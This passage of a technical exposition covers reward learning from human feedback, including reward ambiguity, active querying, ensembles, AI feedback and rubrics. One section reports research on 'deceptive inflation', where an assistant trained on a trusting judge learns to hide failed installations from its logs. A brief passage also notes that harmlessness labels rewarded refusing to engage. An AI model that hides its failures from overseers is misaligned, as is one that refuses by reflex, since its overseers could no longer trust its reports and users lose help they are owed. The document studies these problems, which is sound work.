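Observing more games would not distinguish these explanations, since they predict the same moves in every game. Any reward fits any behaviour, because the planner might ignore the reward. Watching the person in many different environments can remove much of the earlier ambiguity, but it does not necessarily remove this ambiguity. If a machine makes no further assumptions, then whatever it does, some reward that fits the person's behaviour will make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

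Choosing the simplest explanation of a player's moves does not settle what the player wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any such program also gives the policy, with one more instruction to apply the planner to the reward, so no explanation can be much shorter than the policy itself. "Wants to make exactly these moves" is close to that limit, because it needs only the policy and a line that awards a point for following it. "Wants to lose" is almost the same length as "wants to win", because the two explanations differ only by a minus sign in the reward and another in the planner.

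They also argue that a sensible account of a real person is longer than these odd ones, because it has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers changed what people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of each error. This is a conjecture, and it may not hold for the chess player, since "wants to win and looks two moves ahead" could be the shortest description of the player's behaviour. Even so, the alternatives would be only a line or two longer, and a difference that small can depend on the choice of programming language.

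People still conclude, usually rightly, that the player wanted to win. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others tend to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that they cannot be learned from observation alone.

### How much has to be assumed

Modest assumptions about how people plan may be enough to identify their goals. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, by Tan, Mann and colleagues, infers goals even from plans that fail, by assuming that people plan a little way ahead, act, and then plan again. Under this assumption, a player who captures a queen and walks into checkmate three moves later was probably trying to win but didn't look far enough ahead to see the checkmate.

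Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner from data using one extra assumption. In one version, they assumed that people are close to optimal, which excludes the chess player who wants to lose. In another, they assumed that they knew what the person wanted in some tasks, and used those tasks to learn how the person plans. For the chess player, this might mean offering a large cash prize for a win and watching how the play changes.

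In their simulations, learning the planner could beat relying on a wrong theory of human error, but the neural network used to approximate the planner was so inexact that its errors outweighed the gain. They also give an example of how a wrong theory can mislead. A student starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. A machine that attributes this to a preference for short-term pleasure might infer that the student enjoys writing at night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

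The theory of error need not be perfect, however. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports that, under suitable conditions, small errors in the model of the person led to only small errors in the inferred reward. A bias can also be informative if the machine's model of the person includes it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so the choice doesn't show which one is. An optimist risks the hole and heads for the larger reward, which shows the machine which one it is.

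The observer could also ask the player. An observer who assumes that people usually mean what they say can treat "I was trying to win" as good evidence, but without that assumption the answer is just more behaviour to explain. The assumption seems safe for chess but less so for broad questions about what someone values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that merely changing the order of such questions can change the answers.

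In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Christiano asks how far such assumptions can go. He supposes we have unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, he thinks the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants "remains wide open".

He argues that accuracy is the wrong test, because a perfectly accurate model of a person also reproduces the person's mistakes. To do better than the person, a machine has to identify which parts of the behaviour to discard, so the theory of error "isn't an afterthought – it's the main affair". He accepts that simple theories of error work in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. By this argument, the theory of error matters mainly when a machine is supposed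 to improve on an expert rather than match one.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

Learning from comparisons depends less on a theory of how people choose, but comparisons also leave things undetermined when the judge cannot see everything. The simulated claw that hovered in front of the camera was an early example. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses the problem using an assistant that installs software while the judge reads only a log. The assistant can switch off error messages, so a log with no message may mean that it never tried the installation or that it tried, failed and hid the failure.

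Suppose that, in a case like theirs, a successful installation is worth 10, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −10 and not trying 0, and that the installation works half the time. A successful installation always appears in the log, but how the judge values a silent log depends on how strongly the judge suspects a hidden failure.

| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks at 20% suspicion | How it looks at 60% suspicion |
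|---|---|---|---|
| Tries, and logs any error | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Tries, and hides any error | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Does not try | 0 | −2 | −6 |

With a trusting judge, hiding errors looks best, so training on the judge's comparisons will produce an assistant that hides them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The assistant makes the judge overestimate its work more than the truly best policy would, and so looks better than that policy. With these numbers, hiding errors no longer looks best once the judge's suspicion passes 50 per cent.

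Suspicion can also make the assistant's work worse. If the installation works only one time in ten, the best course is not to try. A judge with 60 per cent suspicion still values the silent log at −6, but values trying and logging the errors at its true value of −3.5. The assistant therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, to avoid looking dishonest. This is called *overjustification*, in which the assistant does worse work so that the judge underestimates it less.

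Scott Emmons, one of the researchers, gave Filan household examples of both in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child who has to clean the house can sweep the dirt under the couch, or keep carrying the broom through the living room so that the parents see it. Neither definition requires the system to have intentions or any idea of what the judge believes. Trial and error is enough to produce both behaviours, because behaviour that looks better earns more reward.

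Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these faults must appear under fairly general conditions. Suppose that the same events always look the same to the judge, and that training settles on a policy that looks best to the judge but isn't. Compared with any truly best policy that looks worse, this policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them would not prevent these faults.

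Knowing what the judge believes helps only partly. In small simulations, a learner with this knowledge found the best policy in three of four cases where ordinary training did not, though the researchers attributed one of the three to luck. Even with this knowledge, some ambiguity can remain. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant switched off error messages, so the judge's comparisons cannot determine the relative value of those two outcomes, and a reward that greatly favours switching off the messages still fits the judge's answers. And, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, nobody can write down in advance everything a judge might believe about an open-ended task.

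### Several people who are all wrong

Another approach is to keep every reward that fits the demonstrations instead of choosing one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does this for groups in which nobody does the task perfectly. For each demonstrator, someone states a limit ε on how far that person falls short of the best possible behaviour. The demonstrator's *feasible reward set* contains every reward under which the shortfall is at most ε. The method keeps only the rewards that belong to every demonstrator's set.

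Suppose that two drivers value their time equally, at an unknown v dollars an hour, and that neither loses more than $4 in value by choosing the wrong route. Anna refuses a $6 toll that would save her half an hour. Her loss is 0.5v − 6, so v is at most 20. Ben pays a $9 toll to save half an hour. His loss is 9 − 0.5v, so v is at least 10. If the true figure is $15, each driver lost $1.50 by choosing the wrong route, but their choices together still show that an hour is worth between $10 and $20. Seeing Anna make the same choice a hundred more times would not raise the lower limit.

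Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks if the new demonstrator spends enough time in situations nobody has shown before and has a small enough ε. If the demonstrators together cover enough situations, the set can come close to the one an expert would have given, even though none of them is near expert level.

They tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one shortcut and walked past the rest. They scored each learned reward by how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under that reward, so zero is perfect. Going from one demonstrator to 20 reduced the error from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum-entropy method that pooled the same demonstrations, the error fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because the method favours whatever people do often, and most of them walked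 past each shortcut. In a small language-model test, each of five demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools. The learned model ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with all five.

The method still depends on ε, an assumption about how well each person pursues the goal, which behaviour alone cannot reveal. If Anna's choice might have cost her $10, the upper limit on v rises from $20 to $32. If ε is too small, the set of possible rewards may exclude the true one. A reward that treats everything equally always remains in the set, so Kim and colleagues also needed a rule for choosing among the rewards in it. They picked the one that most favours the demonstrators over a policy known to be bad.

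### When to buy a different kind of evidence

Collecting more of the same evidence is worthwhile while new answers still change the estimate of the reward. Once they stop changing it, the remaining error comes from what this kind of evidence cannot show, so the estimate can be stable and still wrong. To check for this, an engineer can write down two rewards that would make the machine behave in importantly different ways, then ask whether people would answer the planned questions differently under each. If they wouldn't, no number of answers to those questions can distinguish the two rewards.

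For the software assistant, reading a log might take 30 seconds and inspecting the computer ten minutes. Under C = n × t × w, 10,000 judgements from logs cost the same as 500 inspections, about 83 hours of work. If the judges are too trusting, the 10,000 judgements will only reinforce the reward model's high scores for silent logs. The 500 inspections would leave more random error but show which silent logs conceal a failure. Lang and colleagues suggest looking for the best mixture of cheap partial views and expensive full ones.

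Other gaps call for other kinds of data. For the chess player, one game with a known prize may reveal more than a thousand ordinary ones. For the napkin thrower, a single comparison could help, or a demonstration in a room with a different bin. Skalse and colleagues proved that two kinds of data together leave less undetermined than either does alone, provided that each settles something the other doesn't. They also found that most kinds of data from one environment leave similar things undetermined, so data from a second environment is a promising addition. These results assume unlimited data, so they do not show which source is most informative in its first hundred judgements.

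## How much a judgement tells, and choosing which to ask for

A developer who can collect only a hundred judgements wants each one to give as much information as possible. Information is usually measured in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. It carries less if the learner could already predict the answer or if the judge sometimes gets it wrong.

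Suppose both answers are equally likely and the judge is right with probability p. The information in the judgement is then

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

| How often the judge is right | Bits per comparison | Comparisons needed for 10 bits, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 10 |
| 95% | 0.71 | 14 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 19 |
| 75% | 0.19 | 53 |
| 60% | 0.03 | 344 |

A judge who is wrong a quarter of the time gives the learner about a fifth of the information that a judge who is always right would, because the learner doesn't know which answers are wrong. The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time. If every pair had a right answer and the contractors made mistakes independently, each was right about 84 per cent of the time, and each comparison gave the learner 0.36 bits.

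### Chosen questions and random ones

Ten bits are enough to pick out one value among 1,024. Suppose a robot has to learn how far to keep its hand from a glass. There are 1,024 possible distances, and a person who never makes a mistake will say whether any given distance is too small. If the robot always asks about the middle of the remaining range, the first answer leaves 512 distances, the second leaves 256, and the tenth leaves one. If it asks about distances at random, ten answers leave about 170 on average. Finding the exact distance takes about 680 random questions, because the robot has to happen to ask about the distances on either side of the boundary.

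*Active querying* means choosing the most informative judgements to ask for. The large saving in this example depends on the distances having an order, which lets one answer rule out many of them. If the robot were looking for a person's favourite among 1,024 unrelated tunes and could only ask "is it this one?", each "no" would rule out only one tune. It would need about 512 questions on average, however carefully it chose them.

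Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found both cases when they applied active querying to demonstrations. Their algorithm picks individual situations and queries the expert on what to do in each, instead of recording whole performances. To choose a situation, it samples reward functions that fit the actions demonstrated so far, using Ramachandran and Amir's method, and works out how to act in every situation under each one. It then picks the situation where the resulting actions vary most. Variation in the rewards themselves would be a poor guide, since very different rewards can lead to the same action.

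In a toy problem, the algorithm had to find the highest point of a curve between −1 and 1. The peak was at 0.15, and the algorithm asked about 0, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.2, nearly halving the range each time. On a 15 by 15 grid with one unknown goal square, it matched the accuracy of random questioning with about a third as many demonstrated actions. But on a 10 by 10 grid where every square had its own unrelated reward, choosing the questions gave no visible advantage, because the expert's action in one corner gave almost no information about the other squares, much as with the tunes.

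### Questions that people can answer

Robots can also choose which comparisons to ask for. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, studied driving, where people may find it hard to demonstrate an aggressive manoeuvre but easy to say which of two they prefer. Their algorithm creates two new manoeuvres that the car could physically perform, designed so that the person's answer should rule out as much as possible of the remaining range of rewards. This rule is called *volume removal*. In simulation, it found the right reward faster than asking questions chosen without regard to what they would reveal.

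*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) proved that volume removal counts a choice between two identical options as a perfect question. The learner can't predict which one the person will pick, so the rule rates the answer as highly informative even though it reveals nothing. Volume removal works in practice only because the search usually settles on a reasonable question before it finds this useless one. It can still produce questions that are nearly as bad, such as whether a robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

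Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with the expected information in the answer:

information = the learner's uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty when answering

The second term is an average over all the rewards the learner still considers possible. Suppose the person's favourite speed lies somewhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, and each metre per second away from it lowers the reward by 1. Comparing 4.9 with 5.1 and comparing 2 with 8 both test whether the favourite is above or below 5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would answer the first question correctly only 55 per cent of the time, so it yields about 0.007 bits. The second yields about 0.76 bits, about a hundred times as much, and takes the same few seconds to answer.

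In simulations, the robot learned faster with the new rule than with volume removal, and people who used the rule with a real robot arm rated its questions easier. Bıyık and colleagues also worked out when the robot should stop asking. Every question takes the person's time, so the robot should ask another only while the answer is expected to be worth more than that time.

### Ratings, comparisons, corrections and demonstrations

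People give robots many kinds of feedback besides comparisons. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, put them on a common footing by treating each one as a choice from a set of options. The probability of choosing option c is

P(c) = e^(β r(ψ(c))) / sum of e^(β r(ψ(c′))) over every option c′

Here ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c stands for, r is its reward, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. The formula is the Bradley-Terry model when the options are two clips, and the maximum-entropy rule for demonstrations when the options are every possible path.

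The formula also covers feedback that doesn't look like a choice, such as switching off a robot that is reaching across a wine glass. Pressing the off button stands for what the robot had done so far followed by standing still, and leaving the button alone stands for whatever the robot was about to do. The robot can therefore treat the press as a preference for the first behaviour over the second, and learn to avoid reaching across glasses in future.

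A choice among N options carries at most log₂ N bits, so we can roughly compare kinds of feedback by the most bits they can provide per second of human time. The table does this for a robot arm. The time for a comparison is typical of Christiano's experiments, but the other times and the numbers of options are invented for illustration.

| Feedback | Options | Most it can tell | Time | Most per minute |
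|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating out of ten | 10 numbers | 3.3 bits | 4 seconds | 50 bits |
| Comparison | 2 clips | 1 bit | 4 seconds | 15 bits |
| Correction | A push in one of 6 directions at one of 10 moments, or no push | 5.9 bits | 30 seconds | 12 bits |
| Demonstration | 1,024 distinguishable paths | 10 bits | 2 minutes | 5 bits |

A demonstration provides the most information per answer but the least per minute, unless recording it takes no extra time, as with the Pittsburgh taxi drivers, or comparisons are slow. Someone who needs an hour to compare two research plans provides at most one bit of information in that hour. Written comments on the plans can convey more because there are far more possible comments than outcomes of a comparison. This may be one reason Ye and Benton's graders learned more from comments than from scores.

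These figures are also only upper limits, and ratings probably fall furthest below theirs. Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people reward and punish a robot according to how its performance compares with what they expected. This may be one reason Christiano's team found scores inconsistent. Demonstrations lose information too. Robot arms are awkward to steer, so part of the recorded path reflects the controls rather than the person's wishes. People may also want a robot to behave differently from how they do. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, mention drivers who don't want an autonomous car to drive as aggressively as they do.

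Ranking several answers is a cheap way to raise the maximum information a judgement can carry. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 ways, so a ranking of nine carries up to 18.5 bits. OpenAI's team extracted 36 comparisons from one such ranking. Because these comparisons overlap, together they carry at most 18.5 bits, whereas 36 separate comparisons could carry up to 36.

### What mixing kinds of feedback gains

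If the errors in different pieces of feedback are independent, a learner can combine the feedback by multiplying the probabilities of the pieces under each possible reward. In a simulation by Jeon and colleagues, a robot arm had to balance efficiency against its distance from a person and from a table, and there were 1,371 candidate rewards. An engineer first wrote a reward that worked in two training layouts. Many candidates fitted it, but some sent the arm too close to the person or the table in two new layouts. Adding one improved path and one comparison ruled out every candidate that led to bad behaviour in any of the four layouts.

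The learner can also request whichever kind of feedback it expects to be most informative next. Jeon and colleagues tried this on simulated grids where the reward depended on three features. Demonstrations were best at first, when the learner knew little, and comparisons were best later. An expert's demonstration mainly reveals which path is best. Once every reward function the learner still considers plausible has the same best path, another demonstration adds little. Those reward functions may still rank two worse paths differently, though, and comparing the two paths can test which ranking is right.

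Jeon and colleagues counted the number of answers, though, rather than the time they took. At the times in the table, one demonstration takes as long as 30 comparisons, so counting time could change which a learner should ask for first. They note that a learner can consider the time each takes when it chooses.

Palan and colleagues used this order with a real robot arm and 15 volunteers. Each volunteer gave demonstrations, which narrowed the range of possible rewards, and then ranked new paths against their own demonstration. Training the arm to reach for an object took about 30 minutes of human time. The volunteers rated the result closer to what they wanted than that of IRL alone, and they preferred this way of training.

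Multiplying probabilities overstates what the learner knows if the same misunderstanding affects several kinds of feedback. Someone who hasn't noticed that the robot scratches the table won't account for the scratches in their corrections, comparisons or ratings.

### Asking where reward models disagree

A reward for written answers has no short list of possible values for a learner to halve, and a single neural network gives no indication of how far to trust its scores. The usual remedy is to train an *ensemble*, several reward models that learn from the same judgements but start from different random values. The models tend to agree on an answer's score when the judgements are enough to determine it, so another judgement should help where they disagree.

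| Pair of answers | Four models' predictions that the judge will prefer the first | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Two wordings of the same sentence | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0 bits |
| A polite answer and an insulting one | 95%, 95%, 95%, 95% | 0 bits |
| A brief answer and a detailed one | 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% | 0.62 bits |

The average prediction is 50 per cent for both the first pair and the third, so a single model that gave only the average could not distinguish them. For the first pair, every model predicts that the judge will have no preference. For the third, each model predicts a clear preference, but their predictions differ on which option the judge will prefer. In 2017, Christiano's team tried a simple version of choosing pairs by this disagreement, using three networks, and had mixed results.

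*Thompson sampling* uses an ensemble differently. The algorithm picks one of the plausible reward models at random and chooses the answer that model scores highest. For a comparison, it does this twice and asks the judge which of the two answers is better. The judge never sees answers that no plausible model scores highly, so the judge's work goes towards finding the best answer. A third approach looks for pairs with a large expected gap in quality. The label gives somewhat less information because the judge's answer is easier to predict, but the pair clearly contrasts good work with bad.

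*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, suggests that developers can choose the judge as well as the question. By the first table, a judge who is right 95 per cent of the time provides almost four times as much information per comparison as one who is right 75 per cent of the time, and so may be worth almost four times the pay.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

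In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much a language model could gain from fresh answers and well-chosen questions. Their policy was a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. They had 200,000 training prompts and collected one comparison per prompt, in batches of 64, with four algorithms:

| Algorithm | Source of the answers | When training happens | Pair for the judge |
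|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the comparisons | Random |
| Periodic | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 comparisons | From scratch at each replacement | Random |
| Online | The current policy | After every batch | Two of 16 answers, at random |
| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | After every batch | The two of 16 answers on which an ensemble disagrees most |

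All four train a reward model and then use its predictions to train the policy. An answer becomes more likely if the reward model gives it more than an even chance of beating the answer beside it, and less likely otherwise. With online training, this works for a while and then the policy's performance collapses. Asghari and colleagues prevented this with what they call an *affirmative nudge*, a small positive number ε added to every signal:

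signal = predicted chance that this answer beats the other − ½ + ε

Suppose the reward model gives the first answer an 80 per cent chance of winning. Without the nudge, the signals for the two answers are +0.3 and −0.3. With a nudge of 0.05, they are +0.35 and −0.25. A plausible reason this helps is that making an answer less likely doesn't control which other answers become more likely, and some of those may be nonsense. The nudge shifts the balance slightly towards reinforcing answers the policy gave. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy also avoided the collapse, but neither performed as well.

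The ensemble's 100 members share one large network and differ only in the small networks on top of it, which together add less than 5 per cent to the reward model's size. Each member combines a random network that never changes with one that learns. Training makes the members' predictions similar on answers like those already judged, while the fixed random networks keep their predictions different on other answers. The fixed networks help because ordinary networks trained on the same data can all make the same wrong guess about something new.

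For each prompt, the algorithm considers all 120 pairs among the 16 answers and picks the pair for which the members' predictions vary most. One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The most informative pair was "positive" and "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

The version with information-directed exploration matched 200,000 offline comparisons with fewer than 20,000. This measured gain of more than ten times compares with two to five times in earlier work on choosing comparisons for language models. Choosing the comparisons accounts for only part of the gain. The online algorithm used random pairs and still did much better than the offline one, because it learned from the current policy's answers. The gain also depended on a reward model, since versions that trained the policy directly on the comparisons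 did much worse.

The simulator that made the comparisons in place of people was a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. Its preferences were probably too complex for the 9-billion-parameter model to copy exactly, which makes the test more realistic. In other ways the simulator was ideal for the learning algorithm, because its choices followed the Bradley-Terry model, as the algorithm assumes, and its preferences never changed. The final evaluation used the same simulator to compare the policies' answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would have scored higher for it.

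For the thousandfold forecast, Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each algorithm's results,

win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

where n is the number of comparisons and a and b are fitted constants. They extended the curves until information-directed exploration with a million comparisons matched offline training with a billion. A billion is 5,000 times the number of training prompts in the experiment, and at that distance small errors in b matter a great deal. If the curves pass through the measured tenfold gain but b for offline training is really 20 per cent higher than the forecast implies, the gain at a million comparisons falls from 1,000 times to about 240.

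### ActiveUltraFeedback

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared many more ways of choosing a pair. For each prompt, 30 language models from 12 families wrote an answer, an ensemble estimated the quality of each answer and how uncertain that estimate was, and a selection rule picked two answers for a large language model to judge. The researchers then used the finished dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model.

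The table gives the improvement over the starting model in points out of 100. The policy's score is an average over four benchmarks, and the reward model's comes from RewardBench 2. Differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model could be due to chance.

| How the rule picks two of the 30 answers | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
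| Two likely winners, by Thompson sampling | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| A likely best and a likely worst answer, by Thompson sampling (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| The pair with the largest gap on an optimistic estimate (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| Always a large Qwen model's answer over a tiny one's, with no judge | +13.7 | +10.0 |

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected with the two large-gap rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs. This is the basis for the claim that active selection can give similar results with as little as one-sixth of the data. The saving was smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on a full dataset chosen without active selection.

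The policies also did well when trained without a judge, on pairs where a large model's answer was assumed to be better than a tiny one's. The judge would usually have agreed, so its verdict on such a pair carries little information. The policies trained with DPO evidently learned most from the answers themselves, which show clearly what to do and what to avoid. However, this shortcut produced a poor reward model and worked much less well with two alternatives to DPO. The large-gap rules remained among the best with both alternatives.

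The method saves judgements but not computing, because 30 models must answer every prompt before the rule can choose two of the answers. Melikidze and colleagues also generated all the judge's scores in advance to compare the rules.

### A guarantee on the number of labels

In February 2026, Zhao and Jun studied the problem theoretically in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. They assumed a fixed collection of pairs, a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, and judges who follow a model such as Bradley-Terry. They aimed to predict the preferred answer in every pair correctly, with a chosen level of confidence.

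For each pair, the algorithm keeps an estimate of the reward gap and a margin of error. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 3, give or take 2, and another has a gap of 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first is less precise, and a standard statistical design would ask about it again. But its gap is almost certainly positive, so the learner already knows which answer is better. The second gap could be on either side of zero. Zhao and Jun therefore ask about the pair with the largest *remaining uncertainty*:

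remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated gap

The first pair scores −1 and the second 0.3, so the next question goes to the second.

They work out the saving for a case with d pairs, where labelling one pair gives no information about the others. All the gaps are 1 except one small gap, ε. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a standard design needs about d/ε² labels, because it samples every pair as often as the hardest one requires. Choosing pairs by their remaining uncertainty needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200.

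Zhao and Jun also prove a limit on the number of labels that a more elaborate version of the method needs. The limit depends on how close the pairs in the actual collection are, whereas earlier guarantees covered only the worst case. They find that its main term is close to the fewest labels any equally reliable method could need, as long as no gap is very large.

The guarantee covers predictions about pairs, and Zhao and Jun leave open how much a language model trained on those predictions would improve. Near-ties take many labels to settle, since the number needed grows with 1/ε², yet a policy that picks the worse of two almost equal answers loses only ε. Many of the labels may therefore go to distinctions that hardly affect the policy.

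### Why the studies favour different pairs

Asghari and colleagues had success asking about pairs whose outcome was uncertain, but a similar rule gave worse policies than random choice in Melikidze and colleagues' experiments. This is most likely because the two studies use the judgement for different things.

| What the judgement is for | Pair worth asking about |
|---|---|
| Improving a reward model that will score new answers | One on which plausible reward models disagree |
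| Ranking every pair in a fixed collection correctly | A near-tie that is still unsettled |
| Giving DPO an example to learn from directly | A good answer and a clearly worse one |

In the DeepMind system, the judge's verdict corrects the reward model, which then scores many other answers, so a verdict that everyone could have predicted would correct nothing. DPO instead trains the policy on the chosen pair itself. When Melikidze and colleagues picked pairs by ordinary Thompson sampling, they often got two strong answers, and training then made one of them less likely because of a small and possibly mistaken preference.

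The results for reward models partly support this explanation. Choosing the most uncertain pairs was one of the two worst rules for policies, but for reward models it did about as well as random choice or slightly better. DeltaUCB, which looks for large gaps, produced the best reward models too, though. The source of the answers may also matter, because sixteen answers from one model differ much less than answers from 30 models of very different sizes. The DeepMind system therefore had few really large gaps to choose from.

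### When random choice does as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found almost no benefit from active querying. They trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO on fresh answers from the current policy. Their active method picked the prompts for which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest reward gap according to the policy itself. Random choice usually matched or beat its win rates, whether the judge was a small reward model or one of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Each cycle of choosing and training also took about 20 times as long with the active method as with random choice.

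Active querying did prevent some collapses in performance. With Gemma-2B, the weakest model, random choice lowered average scores on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 points because some runs collapsed. With active querying, the scores stayed within half a point of where they started. The effect was much smaller for the stronger models.

Oh and colleagues think fresh answers from a well-trained model are already so informative that choosing among them adds little. They tested only one selection rule, and others have done better. *ActiveDPO* (2025), for example, reports gains across several models and datasets with a rule that uses the language model's own implied reward to pick the pairs. The large-gap rule in ActiveUltraFeedback also had an advantage over theirs, because it could choose among answers from 30 models and used a separate ensemble to judge their quality. A policy's own estimate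 of which of its answers is better may be too unreliable to guide the choice.

Choosing which comparisons to ask for also has to save more money than it costs. Christiano's team spent about $36 on 5,000 comparisons of Atari clips, so spending $2,000 on computing to avoid that many makes no sense. It does make sense when the comparisons need a specialist. Even then, the developer should check how long the chosen questions take to answer, because an algorithm that looks for difficult cases will tend to find ones that people have to think about. In the formula C = n × t × w, halving n saves nothing if t doubles.

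## Replacing human judgements with AI judgements and automatic checks

Even when an algorithm chooses its questions well, someone still has to answer each one. A person can save more time by writing a standard once, as a principle, a marking scheme or a test, and having a machine apply it as often as training requires. In Melikidze and colleagues' experiments on choosing pairs, for example, a language model already did the judging.

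Suppose experts write 100 *rubrics*, each a list of criteria for answering one question, and a language model applies each rubric to 10,000 answers. This produces a million training signals. If a rubric takes two hours to write and an expert costs $100 an hour, the supervision costs $20,000, or two cents a signal. Having experts spend five minutes on each answer instead would take about 83,000 hours and cost $8.3 million. But a mistake in one rubric can affect 10,000 signals.

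### Written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, described how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless without human labels for harm. The "constitution" was a list of 16 short principles.

1. A model that has learned only to be helpful answers a prompt designed to provoke a harmful reply.
2. The model criticises its answer under a principle drawn at random, then rewrites the answer. It does this four times.
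3. A pretrained model learns to imitate the rewritten answers.
4. This new model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judging model chooses between them under another random principle. One principle asks which answer a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.
5. A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on its scores.

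The judging model's probabilities serve as the labels, so a 60–40 choice counts for less than a 95–5 one. Using a model's judgements in place of a person's is called *AI feedback*.

The judging model made 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness, but people still supplied 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, wrote 42,496 of the provoking prompts, and made more than 18,000 comparisons to test the results.

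In those tests, the new assistant was less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm, at a given level of helpfulness. Part of the difference probably comes from the instructions. The workers who wrote the earlier labels chose the more harmless answer, which rewarded refusing to engage, whereas Anthropic asked the testers to prefer answers that explained why the assistant objected. With written principles, a developer can correct such a mistake by editing a sentence and running the labelling again. When too much training made their assistant preachy and prone to telling users "you are valid, valued, and cared for", Bai and colleagues rewrote some of the principles to discourage overreaction, and the answers seemed to improve.

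In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google researchers Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained some policies on labels from people and others on labels from a language model, then asked people to judge the results.

| What people judged | Trained on AI labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful dialogue: preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
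| Harmless dialogue: answers rated harmless | 88% | 76% |

The small differences in the first two rows could be due to chance. An AI label cost about 6 cents and a human label 67 cents. A million AI labels would therefore cost about $60,000, so in the 100-rubric example, running the judge would cost more than writing the rubrics. Combining AI and human labels did no better than human labels alone. Most people can judge the tasks tested, so the results don't show whether a model could replace the judgement of a doctor or a lawyer.

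### Rubrics

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves most of the judgement to the model. A rubric leaves less, because it lists what a good answer to a particular question should contain. The simplest way to turn it into a reward is

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

In this example, a parent asks about a two-month-old baby with a fever. This table uses the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) for essential, important and optional criteria and for pitfalls.

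| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the baby needs to see a doctor at once | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Asks how the parent took the temperature | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Suggests noting when the baby feeds | 0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.76 | 0.66 |

Answer B could kill the baby but scores only slightly lower than answer A. Giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten avoids fixed weights, and worked best in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments.

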